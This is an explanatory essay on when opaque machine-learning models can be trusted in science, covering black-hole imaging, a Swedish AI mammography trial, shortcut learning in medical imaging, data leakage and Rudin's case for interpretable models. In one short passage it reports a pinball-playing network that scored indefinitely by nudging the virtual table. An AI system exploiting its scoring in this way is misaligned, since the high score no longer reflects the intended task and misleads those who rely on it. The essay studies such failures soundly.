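Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar failure in cosmology. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. From a single galaxy, their model could estimate how much matter its universe contained to within about 10 per cent. But a model trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, could not do this for galaxies from another family, SIMBA, or vice versa. The two families may differ in some important way, but this is hard to check because nobody knows what the models had learned. Tests within one family would not have revealed the problem, however good the results, and real galaxies may differ from those in both families.

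In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, the statisticians Rodu and Baiocchi (2023) use the term "outcome reasoning" for judging an algorithm by its results. They date the practice to the 1980s and describe it as extraordinarily productive. It most often takes the form of the common task framework, in which research groups compete to make the best predictions on a shared dataset. The competition shows which algorithm did best on those data, but Rodu and Baiocchi find that it provides no foundation for using the winner in the real world. They also think a large class of prediction problems is unsuitable for outcome reasoning.

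Rodu and Baiocchi accept that outcomes can guide real use in some problems, and they offer a framework to help people without technical training recognise those problems. Weather forecasting is plausibly one, because forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right and can go back to an older model if a new one does badly. An engineer who uses a neural network to predict whether a nuclear waste store will leak in 300 years may have an impressive score from a test on other data, but by the time anybody learns whether the prediction was right, it will be too late to change the model.

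### Asteroids and black holes

Doboszewski and Elder think that scientists can deal with many of these difficulties by looking at how a network fits into the rest of an investigation. They start with a simple case, in which Kruk and colleagues (2022) wanted to automatically find the trails that passing asteroids sometimes leave in Hubble Space Telescope images. In the first year of the project, 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 trails in Hubble images. Kruk's team used the volunteers' classifications to train a neural network with Google's AutoML service, then ran it on the whole archive up to March 2021. The network found 2,487 possible new trails. The scientists examined these themselves and confirmed 1,701, of which 670 matched known objects.

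Nobody knew how the network recognised a trail, but for this purpose it hardly mattered. Astronomers already knew what asteroid trails look like, so there was little link uncertainty, and they could check each image themselves. In principle, people could have searched the whole archive without the network, but it would have taken far too long.

The scientists confirmed only about two-thirds of what the network found, so the network was reliable only in combination with their review. Experts who examine only the images a network flags will catch its false alarms but not the trails it missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to search a sample of the images it didn't flag.

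From this and other cases Doboszewski and Elder derive four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

- C1: The training data are large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- C2: Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices may have introduced.
- C3: Researchers first test the method in an area that they have already explored by other means.
- C4: The results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

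The first two conditions always apply. If C3 also holds, scientists can trust the method for more work of the kind they tested it on, even if it is completely opaque. To trust it for other kinds of work, they need C4. Doboszewski and Elder would regard a claimed discovery that rested mainly on machine learning as rather unreliable without independent evidence or an argument that the method is reliable.

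They developed these conditions for the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that astronomers use to photograph black holes. The telescopes sample only a small part of the incoming signal, so many different images are compatible with the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. This work is slow; the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, and the next image, from 2018 data, appeared only in 2024. Future telescopes will produce much more data, and neural networks could help clear the backlog.

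When astronomers photograph the same black hole again at the same resolution, they can compare a network's image with one made by the older methods, so C3 holds. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable networks in this work. If the network's image shows something unexpected, the older methods can help establish whether it is real.

Medeiros and colleagues used a method called PRIMO to make a new image of the M87 black hole from the 2017 data, about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how coarse and fine features relate in such images, and used this to add detail too small for the telescopes to resolve. Doboszewski and Elder do not regard conclusions drawn from the added detail as reliable, because no independent method can check that detail. Agreement with the 2019 image would not establish its reliability either, since the PRIMO team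 relied partly on a mass estimate from the same data. Doboszewski and Elder are more comfortable with the blurred version that Medeiros and colleagues also published, which has the telescopes' normal resolution.

PRIMO does not use a deep network and is less opaque than methods that do. Astronomers can see how it adds detail to an image, but they cannot tell from this whether the detail matches the real black hole. In this case, a fairly transparent method is harder to trust than an opaque one whose results astronomers can check.

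Doboszewski and Elder were most troubled by the simulations of hot, magnetised gas that astronomers use to interpret their images and to work out properties such as a black hole's mass. They consider these simulations a black box, even though no machine learning is involved. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the Event Horizon Telescope team compared such simulations with 11 facts drawn from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all 11. Two matched nine, failing only on how the source varies over time. Six experimental simulations passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

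The team could not say why the simulations failed. They might leave out some physics, one of the measurements might be wrong, or the numerical methods might be at fault. People wrote these simulations from known equations, yet nobody can trace a particular failure to a particular assumption. The images do not depend on the simulations, but PRIMO learns from simulations of this kind and may reproduce their faults, at least if anybody uses it on Sagittarius A*.

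Opacity did little harm in the asteroid search, where the scientists could check each result and discard the bad ones. It matters much more for the simulations of Sagittarius A*, because they have failed their tests and astronomers do not know what to change. Evidence that a method is reliable can justify using it without understanding it, but if the method fails its tests, scientists need to understand how it works to fix it.

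Doboszewski and Elder argue that if scientists can establish the reliability of opaque methods for something as remote and extreme as a black hole, they can probably do so for easier cases in other sciences. But black holes, though hard to observe, are an easy case in other ways. Scientists can observe M87's black hole again next year, and, as Doboszewski and Elder point out, a biased result about it is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm.

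### Treatments that nobody could explain

A wrong answer in medicine can kill someone. In the Scientific American reprint, Andrea Vedaldi imagined a cancer network trained on old mammograms that might flag tissue in a woman who appears healthy. He thought she could find it even harder to decide on a preventive mastectomy than a woman who knows she carries a high-risk genetic variant, because she wouldn't know what her risk factor was.

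A good record would give Vedaldi's patient some of what she needs. If doctors had followed earlier patients for long enough, they could tell her how many women with her score had developed cancer within ten years. They still could not tell her whether a drug would lower her risk, because the network had learned only which images tend to precede cancer. Researchers would have to test the drug in a trial of women with high scores. They could do so without knowing which features of the images the network used, although knowing might help them choose a drug.

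Some defenders of opaque models reply that doctors have never waited for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

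On this view, when doctors know little about the causes of a disease, showing that something works is more important than explaining why. A rule that preferred a simple model to a more accurate opaque one would harm the patients whose illnesses the simple model missed. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretable models usually have to be less accurate.) The argument does not support using opaque models for everything. Regulators could restrict a model to the tasks on which it has passed a test, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

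The history of medicine shows that demanding an explanation can do harm, but trial results may go out of date much sooner for networks than for drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly, whereas a network may perform differently when a hospital buys a new scanner or the manufacturer updates the software. Lithium also shows that people keep looking for a mechanism after finding that a treatment works, and nothing in the argument suggests that they should stop.

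### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Sweden has carried out a large test of this kind. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, one radiologist read the mammograms that software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated as high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

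The software, Transpara, uses a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network well suited to images. It gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the manufacturer calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score, and only a score of 10 indicates elevated risk. If about 90 of every 100 examinations need one reading instead of two, the number of readings falls from 200 to 110, or by 45 per cent. This is close to the 44 per cent reduction in workload that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports from the trial.

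Reducing radiologists' workload would be no benefit if they missed more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A later analysis found a 29 per cent increase in detection. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

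The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the trial's main outcome instead. These are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
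|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and the researchers had set the limit at 20 per cent more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI support passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Ecancer's announcement, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, nevertheless claims a 12 per cent reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, but the researchers presented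 this only as a descriptive finding.

The confidence interval is wide because rare failures are hard to measure. More than 100,000 women took part, but the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, because a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. The difference held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

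MASAI is much better evidence than a high score on a set of old mammograms. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so the researchers could attribute a difference in results to how radiologists read the images. The trial also tested the software in use, on the women it was meant to help, so distribution shift is much less of a worry for Swedish screening in those years. Another country with different equipment, or a later version of the software, would need separate evidence.

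The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with software. Research on such combinations often looks for complementarity, which means that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. MASAI could not show this, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat past complementarity as one more indicator of reliability, but a modest one. Two poor judges can achieve it while still performing poorly together, and a good average can hide worse results for some groups. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to follow the software in a particular case. Existing definitions also do not specify how well it should hold up when the data change.

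Radiologists who see the software's marks before they decide are not an independent check on it. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score was above a set level, radiologists met to discuss the examination, even if neither of the first two had picked it out. This arrangement saves less work than MASAI's, but it comes closer to Doboszewski and Elder's fourth condition.

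In both studies, somebody could soon find out whether a suspicion was correct. When screening picks out a possible tumour, doctors can examine a tissue sample before anyone decides on surgery. Vedaldi's patient has no tumour to sample. Her doctors can tell her how often the network has been right about other women, but if she has the operation, nobody will ever know whether it was right about her.

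## What errors has opacity hidden, and how were they found?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while a computer recorded a camera's view and his steering, then let the network take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel in time to avoid a crash.

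He later described his search for the fault as opening up the black box. According to the Scientific American reprint, he searched by testing how the network responded to many different images. He found that it had been using the grass beside the road to judge which way the road went, and the bridge looked different.

Pomerleau's network had learned a shortcut, steering by the grass instead of the road itself. Both gave the same result on the roads where he trained it, so more driving on those roads would not have revealed the problem. People often cite such cases as evidence that scientists need interpretable models. How far the cases support this depends on whether somebody found the error by looking inside the model, by testing it on new data or by knowing the subject.

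### How a shortcut earns a good score

Suppose two hospitals each supply chest X-rays from 1,000 patients. At hospital A, 300 of the patients have a certain disease, and at hospital B, 20 do. A model can identify which hospital an X-ray came from but has not learned to detect the disease. It gives every patient at A a risk of 30 per cent and every patient at B a risk of 2 per cent.

The model's AUC comes from comparing each of the 320 ill patients with each of the 1,680 healthy ones, 537,600 pairs in all, with each tie counted as half.

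- In 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs, the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs, the ill patient is at B and the healthy one at A, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 229,600 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital, so they tie.

AUC = (294,000 + 229,600/2) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, even though the combined AUC of 0.76 would suggest that the model had learned something useful about the disease. The laboratory would discover this by calculating the AUC for each hospital separately. Testing the model on held-out images would not reveal it, because those images would come from the same two hospitals.

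### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Something similar happened with real X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team trained a deep network on images from both and tested it on other images.

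| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

A trivial model that used only the pneumonia rate at each hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The network could have used the same information. When the researchers trained another network to recognise where an image came from, it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that staff place on the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

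To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 per cent and the NIH 0.1 per cent, the network could use the hospital as a shortcut, and the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

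The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own hospital, so performance does not always drop in a new place. But the experiment with altered rates is good evidence of what went wrong with the combined data, and it needed no knowledge of the network's inner workings. The researchers also made heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, and these highlighted the metal tokens. They found another clue by looking through the X-rays. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards, and the hospital stored the department's images with light and dark reversed.

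A more extreme example came in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. The negative ones came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, calls this worst-case confounding. A model that could only tell the two sources apart would have a perfect AUC of 1, and testing it on each source separately would not expose this, because neither source contained both positive and negative cases.

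The researchers therefore tested their networks on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and other areas that radiologists do not use to look for COVID-19. The team also trained a second type of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones. It changed the lungs, as it should have, but often changed the markers and borders too.

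DeGrave and colleagues then edited some X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between one pair of images raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders towards the top corners of the image also raised the odds, since patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

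The Valencia test was enough to show that nobody should use these networks on patients. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on outside data may not be enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. The difference in how patients were positioned, for instance, also appeared in the Valencia data. They conclude that hospitals should not use such a model until somebody has examined what it relies on.

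Zech and colleagues had given a similar warning about collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, and a network may learn to recognise the tube. It would then do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, but it might miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test on those patients would expose the problem. Somebody who knows how doctors treat collapsed lungs could think of that test without examining the network.

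These COVID-19 networks probably harmed few patients, if any. At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found by experiment alone that Hans was usually right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and that he stopped tapping in response to tiny movements the questioner made without noticing.

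The best-known Clever Hans error in image classifiers also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well in the usual test. Heatmaps of the image areas behind their decisions showed that one model relied on the horse and rider, and the other mainly on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and hardly any other photographs did. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing this, since people rarely look through thousands of images.

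The team confirmed this by editing photographs. Without the tag, the model was much less likely to detect a horse, and when the team added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, it classified the car as a horse. This model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type than the deep network, whose output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

But the deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers padded the edges of the others. Aeroplanes usually appear against a plain blue sky, and the network had learned to recognise them partly by the look of this padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they checked heatmaps by eye. They found it with a program that sorts heatmaps into groups, and showed that changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

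They also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the virtual table, which would soon end the game on a real machine. The heatmaps gave the first hint, but anyone watching the network play could have seen what it was doing.

Jeff Clune's fooling images, such as the wiggly lines that a network classifies as a starfish, are a different kind of error because people are unlikely to come across them by accident. His team made them by searching for images that make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, which does not require understanding what the unit does. They are a greater concern for the owner of a retina scanner than for an astronomer, because someone might deliberately try to fool the scanner.

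### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up weighted risk factors.

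Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

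The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the same pattern from the same data, but nobody found the error in the network itself. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the list of features, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

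Data from other hospitals would probably not have exposed the error. If those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the model's predictions would have been correct there too. The mistake was using the predictions to decide who needed treatment, even though they described the risk for people who had already received it. A clinical trial might have revealed this, but only after patients had been harmed.

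Somebody could have found the pattern without a readable model, by counting the deaths among patients with asthma or by giving the network the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without. But they would have had to think of testing asthma, and they would have had to test every other feature to find similar patterns. Users of a readable model can see what it has learned, so they don't have to guess which features to test.

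Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer readable model, which graphs the effect of each feature, to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, and the asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody on the original project had noticed either pattern. The graph for heart rate looked odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded rate was zero, which meant that their heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

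Exposing the asthma error took medical knowledge as well as a readable model. A faithful explanation of the network would have shown, correctly, that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that anything was wrong. Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that even a perfect description of an accurate model does not show how the thing it predicts works. It also helped that the pneumonia records had only 46 features, all with names a doctor would recognise. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, and a list of their effects would mean little to anybody.

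### Data leakage

Many errors in machine-learning research begin before anybody trains a model. One is data leakage, in which the way researchers collect, select or prepare their data creates a misleading link between the inputs and the answer, making the model appear to predict better than it can. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage, in three groups.

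In the first group of errors, researchers do not keep the training and test data properly apart. For example, the same record may appear in both, or a team may use all the data to choose which features to include. In the next group, the model uses features it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it. In the last group, the test data do not represent what the study makes claims about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Another team made a claim about new patients but tested its model on patients who were also in the training data.

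Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of research on predicting court decisions and other legal matters found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These figures do not measure how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the list covers only fields where someone has looked for leakage and reported it.

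Kapoor and Narayanan examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test data had reached the model. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

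Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by working through the code and data. Nobody could have found them by reading the papers, and understanding the models would not have helped much. In Kathleen Creel's terms, they needed transparency about the code rather than about what a model had learned. Leakage can inflate the results of simple models too, and it affected the logistic regressions in these studies. Requiring interpretable models would therefore have prevented few of these errors. They would have been easier to find if scientists had been required to publish their code and data. Features that a model should not have are a partial exception, because a doctor who saw that a model for high blood pressure depended mostly on blood-pressure drugs would recognise the problem at once.

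### What researchers do differently now

Researchers now have better guidance on avoiding such errors. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a 21-question form in which authors argue, step by step, that their model does not suffer from leakage. In May 2024, they and 17 other researchers published guidelines recommending 32 practices for machine learning in science, as Lyon (2024) reports for Princeton. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that, a year earlier, leakage was discovered in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that already had more than 600 citations.

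*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) notes that leakage still appears in published work despite greater awareness and established good practice. It examines whether language models can spot signs of leakage from a study's reported results alone, such as unusually high accuracy or training and test scores that rise almost together. Such a check might catch blatant cases, but the civil war papers suggest that other cases leave no sign in the published text.

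Researchers also increasingly test a dataset for shortcuts before they trust a model trained on it. The idea comes partly from research on a common language task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Several teams found that models given only the second sentence still did much better than chance, so a good score on the full task did not prove that a model had compared the two. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies similar checks to a popular collection of real and fake news, such as trying to identify fake articles from their metadata alone and testing models on topics that were not in the training data. If a model does well without reading the articles, the problem is in the collection rather than in any particular model.

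*Clever Materials* (2026) applies this reasoning to chemistry, where scientists use models to predict properties such as the efficiency of a solar cell or the capacity of a battery. The data come from published papers, and a research group often works on one family of materials for years. A model might therefore infer which group studied a material and predict a typical result for that group. To test this in five prediction tasks, the study trains one model to guess the authors, journal and year from a material's chemical description, and a second to predict the material's properties from those guesses alone. If the second model does nearly as well as a model that uses the chemistry directly, the direct model's score is poor evidence that it has learned any chemistry.

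Medical researchers have developed similar checks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for one particular shortcut in a set of X-rays. The networks could tell positive from negative cases by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 images that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that checks large collections of X-rays before anyone trains a model on them. The software picks out images for a person to review.

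Some researchers are also improving ways to look inside models. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests one such method on image networks in which the researchers had planted a shortcut, so they knew what the method should find. The method gave the shortcut more importance the more a network relied on it, and almost none in a network that had never seen it. Two older kinds of method reported shortcuts that a network had not learned. But the researchers told the method what to look for, which they could not have done with the horse photographs before somebody noticed the tags.

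### How many errors would better testing have caught?

Testing on data set aside from the same source as the training data, which is the usual check, revealed none of these errors, but other tests that treat the model as a black box could have caught most of them.

| Error | How people found it | Could tests alone have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by roadside grass | A swerve, then tests with many images | Yes, and they did |
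| Recognising the hospital | Data from a third hospital system and separate results for each hospital | Yes, and they did |
| Using marks unrelated to COVID-19 | Data from Valencia, then heatmaps and edited images | Partly, because some shortcuts also work on outside data |
| Reading a tag on horse photographs | Heatmaps, then edited images | Yes, with photographs from another source |
| Using the padding around aeroplanes | A program that sorted heatmaps | Yes, if somebody had varied the padding |
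| Rating asthma patients as low-risk | A readable rule and medical knowledge | Not by the usual tests |
| Leakage in civil war studies | Reading the code | Yes, but perhaps only after years of new data |

By this count, better testing alone would have caught five of the seven errors and part of a sixth. This supports caring more about a model's record than about its inner workings. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard Medical School, said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that people should worry more about how often such programs are wrong over time. He thought doctors could use them as black boxes, "like the rest of medicine", if they were reliable enough.

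The count overstates the value of testing in one respect, because the right test is easy to name once the answer is known. Before anybody had made a heatmap, researchers had no particular reason to cut the corner off a photograph of a horse. Testing the model on photographs from another source would have shown that it did worse, but not why. The heatmap suggested a cause, which the researchers then confirmed with experiments. Heatmaps also suggested which parts of the image to edit when researchers tested the COVID-19 networks.

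The asthma case is the best evidence for using models that people can read from the start. Any model trained on the records of treated patients may rate dangerous conditions as low risk because good treatment prevented the harm. The same error could occur outside medicine wherever people have already acted on the danger a model is meant to predict. Fire inspectors, for example, may visit the most dangerous buildings so often that those buildings have few fires.

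The seven errors are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody found. A network might rely on a shortcut that works in every available dataset, on a subject that nobody knows well enough to find its answers odd. No test would have exposed that shortcut yet, so it could not appear in the table. Nobody knows how many such errors exist, or whether current methods for looking inside a network would find them.

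## What does insisting on transparency cost?

Scientists who use only models that people can understand may have to accept worse predictions, do more work, or start later than their competitors. Most of the debate is about predictive accuracy. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, for instance, gave up a good deal of it when they chose logistic regression over a neural network.

### Why a flexible model can predict worse

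One class of models is more flexible than another if it can represent every pattern the other can, and others too. For example, logistic regression is equivalent to a neural network with a single unit. A larger network can represent the same patterns, as well as some that a weighted sum of features cannot, such as a drug helping young patients but harming old ones. The best model in the more flexible class therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best model in the other.

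A better fit does not guarantee better predictions, because some of the patterns in any sample are accidents. Suppose an agronomist wants to predict wheat yields on two types of soil and has data from n fields of each type. The true average yields differ by d, and yields on the same soil vary with a standard deviation of σ. A simple model predicts the overall average for every field, while a flexible one uses a separate average for each soil. On average, the squared error in estimating a soil's true yield is

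- simple model: d²/4 + σ²/(2n)
- flexible model: σ²/n

The simple model's estimate is off by d/2 because the overall average lies halfway between the two soils. The flexible model avoids this error, but it calculates each average from half as many fields, so chance affects it more. It does better only if d² is greater than 2σ²/n. If σ is 1 tonne per hectare and there are 8 fields of each type, the soils must differ by more than 0.5 tonnes per hectare. With 800 fields of each type, the threshold falls to 0.05.

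Flexibility helps when the true pattern is complicated and there are enough data to learn it. Researchers can't tell from the number of parameters whether a more flexible model will predict better, since very large networks often predict well even with more parameters than training examples. They have to compare the models on new data.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, repeats a view common among researchers that more accurate models are generally less interpretable. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks this view has done harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She wants people to use inherently interpretable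 models for decisions such as those about bail and medical treatment, instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes.

Rudin reports that when data consist of meaningful features, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the United States defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also thinks it misleading to compare methods on a fixed dataset, because in practice people look at the results and fix problems in the data. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains.

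Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model produced false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS, the proprietary program used by the courts. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1 per cent of these items wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73).

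This example is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and experts designed it without machine learning. Rudin has better evidence from studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no more accurately than interpretable ones. But all the methods may be close to the highest accuracy the available data allow, since much of what leads to an arrest is never recorded.

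Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. When data are limited, many different models usually do almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If this set of models is large, Rudin argues, it probably includes one that people can understand. The set can easily be large. If a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from slightly better or worse models.

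This makes an interpretable model likely but not certain. For some problems, every accurate model may be a huge network, and even where a readable one exists, somebody has to find it. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter: in a screening programme that covers a million people, half a percentage point means 5,000 more wrong answers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports mixed evidence from other researchers. In 16 classification tasks from drug research, Johansson and colleagues found that opaque models were more accurate, though interpretable ones lost only a limited amount of accuracy. Andrew Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off in public policy problems, but they also didn't find that interpretable models were inherently easier to explain, which weakens the case for preferring them.

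Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems may need a black box, although she had not come across such a problem. She suggests that the law could ban black boxes from certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Neither rule would force anyone to give up a more accurate model.

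### Tables, images and proteins

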